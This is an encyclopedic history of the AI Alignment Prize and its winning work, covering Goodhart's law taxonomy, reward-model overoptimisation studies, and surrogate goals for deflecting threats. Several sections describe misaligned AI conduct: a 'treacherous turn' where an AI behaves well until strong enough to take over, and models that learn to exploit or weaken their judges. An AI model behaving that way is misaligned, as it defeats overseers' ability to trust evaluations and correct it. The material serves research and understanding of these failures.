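# The AI Alignment Prize of 2017–2018 and Later Cash Prizes for Alignment Write-ups

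## Who ran the prize, what the rules were and how the four rounds went

The AI Alignment Prize was a contest for publicly posted ideas on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems, especially ones smarter than people, pursue goals that fit human interests. Zvi Mowshowitz and Vladimir Slepnev ran the contest, and the AI researcher Paul Christiano funded the prizes. It paid out $60,000 in four rounds between November 2017 and January 2019. Entrants submitted blog posts, essays and technical papers. Several other cash prizes for written alignment proposals followed, some much larger. Entrants and observers have disagreed about whether such prizes bring new people into the field or mostly pay people already in it.

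### The field and the people in 2017

Alignment research was a small field in 2017. Some researchers studied the kinds of machine learning systems that companies were already building. Others worked on agent foundations, which is mathematical and conceptual research on what agents, goals and good reasoning are, meant as groundwork for alignment. A typical question is how an agent should choose when others can predict its choice. Funders knew about both kinds of work. *Examples of Possible RFP Topics for 2018 Grants* (2017), a list of subjects on which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute wanted proposals, drew many of its items from two research agendas, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and *Agent Foundations*.

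The second of those agendas came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which described itself in 2016 as a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, doing technical research on smarter-than-human AI. Two other institutes also employed prize winners. The Foundational Research Institute (FRI) looked for ways to prevent suffering on a very large scale, including suffering that advanced AI might cause. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research centre at the University of Oxford that studied the long-term future and threats to it.

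These people held much of their discussion on LessWrong, a site for essays and argument about rationality, AI and the long-term future. The Alignment Forum is a linked site for more technical posts on alignment. The organisers announced the prize on LessWrong and took entries in the comments, and the team then rebuilding the site helped publicise the prize.

Christiano finished a computer science doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2017 and joined OpenAI the same year. He became one of the main developers of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. He also wrote at length about alignment on his blog. Mowshowitz had played the card game *Magic: The Gathering* professionally and had run MetaMed, a medical research company that closed in 2015. By 2017 he was a well-known blogger among LessWrong's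 readers. Slepnev, who posted as cousin_it, had been commenting in the same community for years, including early exchanges with its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky.

None of the three was acting for an employer. When a reader later asked whether people could support the prize through tax-deductible donations to MIRI, Slepnev answered that no organisation was behind it and that "it's just us".

### Christiano's earlier grants

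Christiano had been paying for alignment research out of his own budget before the prize began. In *Funding for alignment research*, Christiano (2017) planned to give about $120,000 that year to independent researchers. He expected to fund between one and twelve months of full-time work at $10,000 a month, with more for an especially strong application, and he was open to part-time work. An application could be as short as a paragraph, but it had to include the proposed research, a timeline and some evidence that the applicant could do the work well (a thoughtful comment on a website might be enough). Christiano would make the decisions alone and would not be accountable to anyone for them.

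Christiano expected most of the money to go either to topics outside the usual machine learning research programmes or to researchers with unusual backgrounds. So the grants, like the prize after them, were open to people without a job in the field. But he warned that many people would do better to follow a more traditional career than to take this kind of funding.

Christiano's document gives conflicting dates for the first grants. The heading is dated August 2017, and the main text mentions a first round "last October" and another in April, totaling $70,000. But the list at the end dates the first round to October 2017, two months after the date in the heading. That round gave $20,000 to Peter Scheyer, $10,000 to Chris Pasek and $10,000 to Ryan Carey, who later won an award in the prize's fourth round. Christiano probably meant October 2016, which fits both the heading and the main text.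 Some doubt remains, because the document says Carey's money had not yet gone out, which would be slightly odd for a ten-month-old grant, and because Christiano edited the document later to add that he had stopped making grants.

The prize took over the topic list from this document. Christiano, in *AI alignment topics*, reproduced the list with the same introduction, down to the words "this funding", and the prize announcement linked to it as a guide for entrants. It has twenty items, nearly all of them open questions. They include:

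- how to train an AI to provide information that helps an overseer evaluate its actions ("informed oversight");
- how to combine a number of fairly capable, fairly trustworthy AIs into a better and smarter one ("amplification");
- whether corrigibility, an AI's disposition to let people correct it or shut it down, tends to reinforce itself, so that a roughly corrigible system would drift towards acceptable behaviour;
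- how to work out what a person wants, even given unlimited time and perfect knowledge of how that person behaves (Christiano called this the "easy" goal inference problem);
- why particular approaches to alignment will not work.

Christiano set two conditions for all of this work. It should advance alignment more than it advanced AI in general, and it should bear on existential risk, which here meant the danger that AI would irreversibly change society's course in ways nobody intended. Short-term problems with AI did not count.

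The grants also came with an unusual option for valuing work after it was finished, which Christiano hoped would make later prizes more effective. The option was based on certificates of impact, an idea he had published in 2014. A certificate is a claim to the credit for a piece of good work. Whoever does the work owns the certificate at first and may sell all or part of it. A buyer treats owning the certificate as equivalent to having done the work, and so should be willing to pay as much for it as for making the work happen. For a philanthropist, buying a certificate for finished work is nearly the same as awarding a prize.

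Under the grants scheme, a researcher whose funding had run out could ask Christiano to put a value on the results. He would name the sum that, in hindsight, he would have been willing to pay for them. The researcher could then sell up to half of the credit and receive

payment = (Christiano's valuation) × (share of the credit sold).

The original grant then counted as an advance and rolled forward to cover the next period.

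In Christiano's example, a researcher named Alice had a six-month contract for $60,000. If he valued her output at $300,000 and she sold 30% of the credit, she would receive $90,000. Alice would then claim responsibility for 70% of the good her first six months had done, and the funder would claim 30%. The split was meant to stop both sides from claiming all the credit, since Alice's grant had used money that could have paid for other alignment work. If Christiano valued the output at only $100,000, selling the maximum share would bring Alice $50,000, less than the first contract had paid. She might then decide not to renew, and would keep the original grant with no formal split of the credit.

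Paying for results in hindsight can reward work that would have been done anyway, a problem Christiano had discussed when he proposed certificates. For example, a funder might buy the credit for some cosmology that particle physicists produced in the course of their own research. Christiano thought the payment might still do good, because without it the physicists might never write up their results in a form that cosmologists could use. He guessed that people leave many easy and useful things undone, and that getting them done matters more than the money lost on work that needed no encouragement. Readers raised the same issue about the alignment prize, asking how much of the winning work was counterfactual, meaning that it would not have appeared, or would have come much later, without the prize.

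### The rules

Mowshowitz and Slepnev offered $5,000 for work that advanced the understanding of alignment in *Announcing the AI Alignment Prize* (2017). Entrants had to write the work themselves, include novel ideas, and first publish it online between November 3 and December 31, 2017. Entries could be any length. The organisers promised to divide the money among one to five winners, with at least $2,500 for first place, $1,000 for second and $500 for any others. They acknowledged that judging was subjective. Mowshowitz and Slepnev helped judge, and Christiano had the final say.

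Technical, philosophical and strategic work all qualified, including research on related social, economic or political issues. The organisers excluded general AI research. They also excluded work on the dangers of existing machine learning systems, unless it was relevant to future AI smarter than people. They thought those dangers were too little studied but outside the purpose of this prize.

The organizers clarified the other rules as entrants asked about them. Teams could enter, and a person could submit several ideas but win only once in the round. A shared online document counted as publication. A paper arguing that alignment was a smaller problem than people thought could qualify, even if its argument didn't help solve the problem. Caspar Oesterheld of FRI noticed that the announcement did not mention decision theory, the study of how agents ought to choose, but he entered his work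 on it anyway and won $2,000.

Anyone who entered early could get feedback and revise before the deadline. This was attractive to amateurs, who seldom have an expert to read their drafts. The organisers told one entrant that the easiest improvement would be to add a simple real-world example to each section. One commenter argued that entrants who wanted to win had reason to hold back good ideas, because later entrants could build on anything already public, even though the field would gain from seeing those ideas sooner. The commenter proposed that Christiano give credit to an entrant whose work others had built on, but the organisers did not add such a rule.

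Early on, a researcher who already worked on alignment professionally asked whether to enter, since it might be better to encourage others to join. Mowshowitz and Slepnev replied that they did not want to exclude experts and urged the researcher to submit. Another reader asked what chance an outsider would have against professionals. The organisers never created a separate category for newcomers, and they never required that an entry be written because of the prize.

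### The four rounds

The first round drew more than 40 entries. Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano (2018) wrote that both the number and the quality of entries exceeded their hopes. They tripled the prize money to $15,000 and named six winners, one more than their rules had provided for.

For the second round, the organisers guaranteed at least $10,000 in total and at least $5,000 for first place, and kept most of the other rules. Previous winners could win again. Scott Garrabrant, a MIRI researcher who had won first prize in round one, listed four posts and asked the judges to choose among them, but they accepted all four as one entry. The organisers received 37 entries and again raised the total to $15,000 (Mowshowitz and Slepnev, 2018).

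Round three kept the same guaranteed minimum but accepted older work. It opened in mid-April 2018, and entrants could submit anything they had posted since January 1, including during round two, provided they had not already entered it. Only 12 people took part. Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) suspected that two and a half months was too short, so they kept round four open from July 15 to the end of the year. People had previously sent in lists of posts on different topics, but in round four each participant could submit only one entry, which could have several parts.

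Round four drew ten entries. In *Announcement*, Mowshowitz and Slepnev doubled the guaranteed minimum to $20,000 and closed the prize, because participation had fallen from round to round.

| Round | Submission period | Entries | Awards | Total paid | Winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | November 3 – December 31, 2017 | Over 40 | 6 | $15,000 | Scott Garrabrant ($5,000); Tobias Baumann, Vanessa Kosoy, John Maxwell, Alex Mennen and Caspar Oesterheld ($2,000 each) |
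| 2 | January 15 – March 31, 2018 | 37 | 5 | $15,000 | Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter ($5,000, shared); Scott Garrabrant ($4,000); Stuart Armstrong ($3,000); Vanessa Kosoy ($2,000); Alex Zhu ($1,000) |
| 3 | April 15 – June 30, 2018 | 12 participants | 2 | $10,000 | Vanessa Kosoy ($7,500); Alexander Turner ($2,500) |
| 4 | July 15 – December 31, 2018 | 10 | 4 | $20,000 | Alexander Turner ($7,500); Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant ($7,500, shared); Ryan Carey ($2,500); Wei Dai ($2,500) |

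The four totals add up to $60,000. LessWrong's wiki page about the prize lists the total as $50,000, but its amounts for the individual rounds match the table, so the lower figure is an addition error. The page also gives the number of awards in each round as the number of winners, but two awards went to pairs of co-authors, so round two had six winners and round four had five.

The 17 awards went to 14 people. Garrabrant and Kosoy each won three times and Turner twice. Their eight awards, one of which Garrabrant shared with Demski, made up $38,000 of the $60,000.

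## Scott Garrabrant's Goodhart Taxonomy

Scott Garrabrant won first prize in round one with a blog post about Goodhart's law. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. The law is better known in a later wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, credit this wording to Keith Hoskin in 1996 and its popularity to Marilyn Strathern.

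Goodhart's law matters to alignment because AI developers can rarely write down exactly what they want. They train a system to raise a proxy, a measurable stand-in such as a game score or the approval of human raters, and hope that this also advances the true goal. Garrabrant argued that at least four mechanisms can make this fail, and suggested different remedies for each. He called the true goal V and the proxy U.

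### Four ways a proxy fails

Regressional Goodhart occurs when the proxy (U) equals the goal (V) plus noise (X). Picking the option with the highest U selects for a high X as well as a high V, so the winner is usually worse than its score suggests. Height helps in basketball, for example, but the league's most valuable player at the time was only 6'3", and a random seven-footer in his twenties would probably not have been as good.

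Suppose that V and X are independent and that each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The expected true value of an option with score u is

E[V | U = u] = u × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)) = u/2.

An option that scores 3 therefore has an expected true value of 1.5, and the other 1.5 is luck. An option that scores 2 has an expected true value of 1, so the higher-scoring option is still the better choice. If the variance of the noise rises to 4, the expected true value of the option scoring 3 falls to 0.6.

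Garrabrant advised still choosing the option with the highest score but not taking that score at face value, and looking for proxies that track the goal more closely. A second proxy with independent errors gives an unbiased estimate of the chosen option's value. In the example, a fresh measurement of the option that scored 3 would average 1.5. Machine learning researchers similarly test a model on data that wasn't used to train it. Garrabrant considered this effect the mildest of the four but also the hardest to avoid, because it appears whenever the proxy and the goal differ at all.

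Extremal Goodhart happens because very high values of the proxy are rare, and the conditions that produce them may differ from those in which people first saw the proxy track the goal. Height usually helps in basketball, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8'11", needed leg braces to walk and would have struggled to play. Humans evolved a taste for sugar when it was scarce and went with good nutrition, and now eat far too much of it.

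Garrabrant also gave a mathematical example in which U and V are correlated normal variables and only points inside a large circle around the origin are possible. The point with the largest U is selected from k samples. At first, increasing k raises both U and V. But with enough samples, the selected point lies at the far edge of the circle in the U direction, where V is zero, because the boundary now determines the outcome instead of the correlation. Without the circle, only the regressional effect remains, and V keeps rising as k increases.

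The AI example is overfitting, in which a model matches its training data so closely that it does badly on new data. The remedy is to choose an option with a high proxy value, but not so high that it leads to unfamiliar conditions. Two ways to do this are regularisation, which penalises extreme solutions, and quantilization, which picks at random from the better options instead of taking the best.

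In causal Goodhart, the proxy is correlated with the goal, but raising the proxy directly does nothing for the goal. For example, someone who wants to be taller might take up basketball after noticing that basketball players are tall. Garrabrant could not think of a good AI example. He argued that most AI systems did not act in settings where the mistake could arise, and that those that did could easily avoid it. One remedy is to choose between existing cases by their proxy value instead of changing that value. A coach can benefit from recruiting tall players, but not from putting the team in high heels. Anyone who must change the proxy can first use statistical methods to check that it causes the goal.

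Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent, whose own goal W competes with V for resources. If that agent knows U will decide the outcome, it has a reason to make high values of U coincide with high values of W. For example, basketball players hoping to turn professional lie about their height. One reader quoted a newspaper story in which a Stanford player recalled the day he told the team's publicist that he wanted to be seven feet tall.

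Garrabrant's AI example was the "treacherous turn", in which an AI with goals of its own behaves well while it is too weak to take over, and stops once it is strong enough. Its good behaviour in training is a proxy for the real goal of permanent good behaviour. An employer can sometimes prevent gaming by keeping a metric secret from employees, but Garrabrant doubted this would work against a superintelligence. The post's other suggestion, which Garrabrant called the best plan available but not a good one, was to pick a very simple proxy and optimise it so hard that an adversary has no room to add anything. For example, asking for the fastest possible route to Mars might rule out plans that also build a hostile superintelligence, since building one takes time. It would also produce a rocket with lethal acceleration, which is an extremal failure.

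### The judges' reasons and the 2018 paper

In awarding the $5,000, Mowshowitz and colleagues called Goodhart's law "simple to understand, impossible to forget once learned" and said it applied equally to alignment and everyday life. The law was already widely known, but Garrabrant had broken it down in a new way, which the judges thought very valuable. They were rewarding a clear explanation more than a technical result. Garrabrant said the taxonomy would probably have stayed a draft without the prize.

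After the post appeared, one reader shortened it to an outline, which Garrabrant added at the top as a quick reference, and others came up with most of the basketball examples. Some readers doubted the categories themselves. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be useful and that the original law does not seem to be about regressional effects at all. Goodhart's law would be very broad if it covered every case of selecting on a noisy measure.

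David Manheim, who had already written at length about Goodhart's law, then worked with Garrabrant on a more formal version of the taxonomy. In MIRI's *New paper* (2018), Garrabrant credited Manheim with helping to write it up in more detail. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes a regulator who cannot observe the true goal and so relies on a metric. The regulator permits only states of the world in which the metric is at least some threshold c. Raising c produces regressional and extremal effects even if the regulator never changes anything in the system.

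The paper divides extremal Goodhart into two cases. In model insufficiency, the regulator has learned too simple a relationship, such as a straight line fitted to a curve that looks straight only in the observed range. In a change in regime, the relationship itself is different at the extremes. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was built for, so its readings stop tracking wind damage.

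Manheim and Garrabrant also describe three kinds of causal failure:

- The regulator acts on a shared cause of the metric and the goal. A teacher who drills general test-taking skills raises pupils' marks on two different tests, but each mark then says less about the other.
- The regulator fixes a variable that lies between the goal and the metric, which cuts the connection.
- The regulator sets the metric directly, like a teacher who alters grades.

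None of these requires a mistake about how the system worked beforehand. A planner may have an accurate model of wind speeds and still make it inaccurate by building so many windmills that they slow the wind. If the regulator misunderstands the causes but only selects among existing cases, the paper classifies the result as regressional or extremal Goodhart.

The adversarial category also has two parts. In adversarial misalignment, the agent already has its own goal and acts in advance, knowing which metric the regulator will use. In a cobra effect, the regulator creates the problem by offering an incentive. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras.

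Manheim entered the paper in round two with a blog post on what the first three categories meant for AI risk, but neither won. The paper left out the post's discussion because, Manheim told the organisers, agreement on those points "proved difficult", and because the paper was meant for readers beyond AI risk.

Garrabrant had suggested using statistics to check that a proxy causes the goal. In the blog post *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* (2018), Manheim disagreed, arguing that people cannot infer causal structure well even from randomised trials unless they test every combination of factors. For example, officials who kill birds to protect crops may discover too late that the birds were also eating insects. Manheim expected AI systems to make this kind of mistake after deployment rather than in tests, because test environments are simple and well specified. Training an AI to keep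 its side effects small would not help much, since the AI would estimate those effects with the same faulty causal model.

A commenter thought that existing research programmes covered the problem, because a well-designed AI would know that its causal model might be wrong and would act cautiously. Another questioned Manheim's claim that inferring causes is computationally intractable. Manheim conceded not being an expert in computational complexity and called the conclusions tentative.

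### Later results on over-optimised reward models

The taxonomy became easier to test once companies started training language models on human preferences. Usually, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model to predict which answer people will prefer. They then train the language model to score well on the reward model, which is a proxy for the goal of giving people what they actually want. Measuring that goal takes many human judgements.

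In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided that cost by using a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. The gold model labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they used most of these to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against each proxy with either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest.

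Gold reward first rose and then fell, while the proxy's own score kept climbing. Gao and colleagues measured how far the model had moved from its starting point with the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Writing d for its square root, they fitted these curves to the gold reward R:

- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

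The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β). It was fitted on values of n up to 1,000 and then correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000.

Gao and colleagues used Garrabrant's four types to interpret the curves. If independent, normally distributed noise were the only problem, the formula from the worked example would apply and gold reward would never fall. It did fall, so there had to be another cause. They attributed β mainly to extremal failure, as the answers moved away from those used to train the reward model, and suggested that α reflected the regressional effect. The experiment did not isolate either mechanism, so these are interpretations of a fitted curve. A causal failure would have looked much like a regressional one, and Gao and colleagues thought their GPT-3-era models were too weak for adversarial behaviour.

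The experiment also included a penalty on the KL divergence, which is a form of regularisation, Garrabrant's remedy for extremal failure. The penalty only had the same effect as stopping training early. It did not improve the gold score at any given KL distance, though Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

#### When noise does more damage

Later theoretical work has shown that the regressional type varies widely in severity. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, kept the equation U = V + X but varied the distribution of the error X. If the error is independent of V and light-tailed (extreme values are very rare), stronger optimisation can raise the true value without limit. If the error is heavy-tailed, extreme scores come almost entirely from error. Selecting for ever higher scores then yields options no better than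 average, and a KL penalty does not prevent this.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. On 16,000 texts written by a language model, the rewards looked roughly normally distributed, although one test on random text was ambiguous. That left the fall that Gao and colleagues saw unexplained, since light-tailed independent errors should not cause one. Kwa and colleagues' best guess was that the errors depend on the true value. For example, suppose true values follow a standard normal distribution and only options with values between −1 and 1 receive noise, with a variance of 4. Nearly all the highest scores then belong to mediocre options.

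Majka and El-Mhamdi studied such dependence directly. If the goal has variance a, the error has variance b and their covariance is c, with everything normal and a greater than b, the expected goal among options scoring above a high threshold m is approximately

m(a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

The goal keeps rising with m, even though its correlation with the proxy among those top options shrinks to zero. They call this case benign. In another of their examples, the error is heavy-tailed and large errors tend to occur where true values are low, so optimisation drives the goal down to its minimum. Garrabrant's description of regressional Goodhart as mild therefore holds for light-tailed noise that is largely unrelated to the goal, but not for all noise.

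An imperfect proxy can also be harmless. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that if a reward is always too high by the same amount, it still ranks every answer correctly, so choosing the highest score does no damage. Drawing on work by Khalaf and colleagues, the paper lists four ways the true reward can change: it can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then rise.

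Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias give the best recent support for the regressional picture in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026). They repeated the gold-model design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the value of n, up to 8,192, at which best-of-n gave the highest gold reward on new prompts.

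That peak grew roughly as the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for log M and 80.3% for the square root of M. Extra data therefore helps little, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the square root of log M by only about 40%.

Aouad and colleagues derived the formula by treating training as a choice among independent normal draws using noisy comparisons, a setup very close to Garrabrant's regressional model. Their theorem sets an upper limit on the gain from a given amount of data and optimisation, but it does not explain why the true reward sometimes falls.

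#### Extremal, causal and adversarial effects

The rise and fall that Gao and colleagues linked to extremal failure has also appeared under other training methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu, Park and colleagues, 2024) shows that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that a sufficiently capable agent will cause a catastrophe by maximising a proxy unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about the true goal. Some proxies still do better than the status quo when the agent's capabilities are suitably limited, which agrees with Garrabrant's advice to stop short of the extreme.

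It is less clear whether larger models reach the harmful region sooner. Gao and colleagues compared policies (the models being optimised) with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, and both peaked at almost the same KL distance. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports a different pattern with a judge that reasons before it scores. A policy with 8 billion parameters peaked near training step 130 and one with 4 billion near step 320, while two smaller ones were still close to their best when the recorded period ended. The two results do not directly contradict each other, because Gao and colleagues measured KL distance and the 2026 experiment measured training steps. The 2026 experiment also does not identify a mechanism.

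Some failures are hard to assign to one type. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a legal-reasoning model on a proxy built from surface features of its answers. The proxy reward climbed from −0.5 to +1.7 over about 15,000 reward calls, while the true reward stayed near zero. Training pushed the answers up to their length limit, much as optimisation reaches the edge of Garrabrant's circle. But the true reward did not rise and then fall, as in the circle example. Causal failure fits at least as well, because the model changed the look of its answers without improving the reasoning.

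Answer length also provides the AI example of causal Goodhart that Garrabrant could not find. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates a world in which a hidden factor makes answers both better and longer, while people care only about the content. The reward model sees a noisy measure of content together with the length, and learns to reward length. Padding an answer then raises its reward without improving it. A statistical correction brings the weight on length close to zero. This supports Garrabrant's remedy for cases where the causes are known. Manheim's objection was about finding the causes, which the simulation cannot test because its designers chose the causal structure themselves.

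Evidence on adversarial Goodhart is thinner. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as its judge, and the trained model quickly learned to exploit the judge's errors. Adding a second player to criticise the answers kept the judge reliable for longer and recovered 45% of the performance gap, although an unconstrained critic could also learn to fool the judge. In the 2018 paper's terms, this is closer to a cobra effect than to adversarial misalignment, because the training itself created the incentive to fool the judge. The experiment did not test for a treacherous turn, in which a model games its evaluation to protect a goal it already has.

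*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) considers what a more capable system might do, and distinguishes gaming a fixed evaluation from weakening the evaluation itself, for instance by producing work that is harder to assess accurately. Better evaluation helps against gaming. The paper offers a conjecture about what happens once an agent can weaken the evaluation, with supporting analysis but no proof.

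## Three round-one prizes for work on threats, decisions and trust between agents

Three of the $2,000 round-one awards went to work on how agents interact, whereas Garrabrant's post was mainly about a single developer or regulator pursuing a flawed proxy. Tobias Baumann of FRI wrote about threats, and Caspar Oesterheld, also of FRI, wrote about decisions that someone else can predict. Alex Mennen, who was unaffiliated, wrote about how one agent can come to trust another's reasoning.

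### Surrogate goals

An AI system that controls money or other resources may attract extortion. If the system tries to satisfy human preferences, the most effective threat against it might be to kill people. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann suggested giving such a system an additional, meaningless goal that it takes as seriously as its real ones. In Baumann's example, Alice fears death threats, so she changes her utility function (the rule that ranks outcomes for her) so that she also cares strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. An extortionist can then threaten to make the sphere, and nobody dies if Alice refuses to pay and the extortionist carries out the threat.

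FRI, which later became the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), had the idea of surrogate goals before the prize. According to CLR's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed it in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann's post was the first published account and introduced the name. Eliezer Yudkowsky independently thought of something similar. Baumann was already employed in the field when the post won, and Mowshowitz and colleagues praised it as a more detailed treatment of a promising idea.

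#### A worked example

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) describe a business owner who lets an AI agent make decisions. A rival threatens to spend $100 on negative advertisements unless the owner leaves the local market. The owner can instruct the agent to treat the rival burning $100 as just as bad as the rival spending it on the advertisements.

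Suppose that leaving the market would cost the owner $300 and earn the rival $300, and that the advertisements would do $500 of damage.

| Agent's response | Rival | Owner (threat: advertisements) | Owner (threat: burning money) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives in | +$300 | −$300 | −$300 |
| Refuses, and the rival carries out the threat | −$100 | −$500 | $0 |

The agent counts the burned money as a $500 loss, although the owner loses nothing, so it responds to both threats the same way. Suppose it gives in 70% of the time. The rival then expects to gain 0.7 × $300 − 0.3 × $100 = $180 from either threat. The owner's expected loss is $360 if the rival threatens advertisements, but only $210 if the rival threatens to burn money. That $210 is the expected cost of giving in, which a surrogate goal does not reduce.

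The rival has no reason to prefer burning money, since both threats are worth $180. Oesterheld and colleagues note that the owner could make the agent slightly less willing to give in to the original threat. If it gave in 65% of the time, threatening advertisements would be worth only $160. But a rival who hasn't heard of the surrogate goal would then meet an agent whose response to real threats had changed.

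#### Conditions and objections

The surrogate goal must not interfere with Alice's ordinary life. Platinum spheres of that size almost never occur, so she can otherwise live as before. Baumann also considered a dormant version, in which Alice objects to a sphere only if someone makes it to carry out a threat. This requires distinguishing threats from ordinary trade, which is difficult.

The goal should also have little to do with the original ones. If Alice chose "prevent murder", a single death threat would target both goals. An extortionist who wanted to raise the stakes might still threaten her life and the sphere together, so Baumann suggested that the goal should treat larger spheres as worse.

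The threatener must believe the goal is real. Once Alice truly dreads platinum spheres, she has a reason to keep quiet about it, so announcing the change is easier before she makes it. Baumann thought credibility might be less of a problem for advanced AI, because a threatener could simulate the system to check its goals, or developers could include the surrogate goal from the start.

Finally, threats should be about as profitable as before, a condition that Baumann called threatener-neutrality. If the new goal made threats less profitable, extortionists might punish agents for adopting it, and would aim the punishment at the original goal. If it made threats more profitable, extortion would increase.

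This last condition is hard to meet when threateners know things that their targets do not. Baumann described this as one of two key obstacles in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*. In the example above, a rival who owned a newspaper might be able to run the advertisements for $40. Threatening to run them would then be worth $198, more than the $180 from threatening to burn money. The agent's owner could get this rival to threaten to burn money instead by having the agent give in to such threats more often, but that would make extortion more attractive to everyone else. Baumann (2019) built a quantitative model of the problem in *Surrogate goals and private information*.

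Surrogate goals may also be less effective in groups. If Alice and her relatives each adopt a different one, making one kind of sphere threatens only one person. A death threat against Alice still affects the whole family, so an extortionist might go back to threatening her life. Baumann proposed that everyone use a shared mapping that assigns similar surrogate goals to similar real goals, but he did not know how agents would agree on one.

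Yudkowsky rejected the idea because the modified agent would not want to stay as it was. Alice now cares about spheres, so she has a reason to protect them with another surrogate goal or to drop the goal. Baumann replied that she could also come to value keeping her new utility function, though he admitted it was unclear how to implement such a commitment. He thought the problem would not arise for an agent that chose a policy for all situations in advance, since it could adopt the policy of taking threats about spheres seriously. Baumann's post argues for a research direction, without a formal model or proof, and leaves many of these questions open.

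#### Tests on language models

Oesterheld and colleagues ran the first experiments. They used GPT-4 to generate 101 scenarios, which they checked and corrected by hand. Each scenario paired an ordinary threat with a matching threat to burn money, and they wanted a model to give in to both equally often.

Simply explaining surrogate goals in the prompt worked poorly. Fine-tuning (training the model further on examples) gave the closest match. A method using three separate prompts did almost as well. The model first checks whether the scenario contains a surrogate threat, then rewrites any such threat as the ordinary threat, and finally responds in a fresh context that doesn't mention surrogate goals.

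The three-step method also had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 scenarios where money might burn for other reasons, it changed the models' behaviour by at most 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for fine-tuning. However, GPT-3.5 often refused to do the rewriting, which left usable results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

The test was fairly easy in some respects, since the agent could only give in or refuse and each surrogate threat had an obvious counterpart. Even strong models initially gave in to pointless threats, such as a threat to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas, about as often as to real ones. The researchers had to add instructions against this. The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, were old by 2026. The experiment had no live threatener, so it does not show whether a real one would believe the agent had the surrogate goal and target that goal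 instead.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are a special case of safe Pareto improvements, a more general idea that Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced in 2022. A Pareto improvement makes at least one player better off and no player worse off. A safe Pareto improvement does this no matter how the players would have behaved without it, so they can accept it even if they disagree about what would have happened.

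Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, give a precise definition. First, remove every action that is always worse for a player than some other action, and repeat until none is left. The new game is a safe Pareto improvement if what remains has the same structure as the original and every outcome is at least as good for each player as its counterpart, with at least one strictly better for someone. "The same structure" means that each player's new payoffs are

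new payoff = m × (old payoff) + b, with m > 0.

The numbers m and b may differ between players.

Their example is a version of Chicken, in which two players each choose to dare or swerve. Player 2 can also concede, which gives Player 1 a payoff of 8 and Player 2 nothing. Swerving is always better for Player 2 than conceding, so conceding can be ruled out.

| Player 1, Player 2 | Original payoffs | New payoffs |
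|---|---|---|
| Dare, Dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Dare, Swerve | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Swerve, Dare | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Swerve, Swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

To get the new payoffs, the players first make a binding agreement about what they will do once each has written "dare" or "swerve" on paper. If Player 1 writes "dare" and Player 2 writes "swerve", Player 2 actually concedes, and Player 1 hands over 3 of the 8. If both write "dare", they hold a lottery with a 5/12 chance that both really dare and a 7/12 chance that both swerve. Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the incentives are unchanged.

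A simple agreement to split the 8 might fail because each player may expect to dare while the other swerves, which pays 5, and no split gives both players 5. The new game avoids this dispute if people play it just as they would have played the original, which Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume but do not prove.

They studied three ways to make such agreements possible more often. Players can commit to destroy some of their own payoff, pay each other, or sell a financial contract to an outsider. In a Chicken game without the option to concede, every outcome has a total payoff of 6 except a crash, which has −18. The players can agree that after a crash they will play one of the better outcomes, adjust their payoffs to match those of a crash, and give the remaining 24 to whoever holds the contract. If each player dares with probability 1/6, the contract is worth 24 × 1/36 = 2/3 to a buyer. The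 players keep the sale price whatever happens, but the buyer is making a bet and may lose money.

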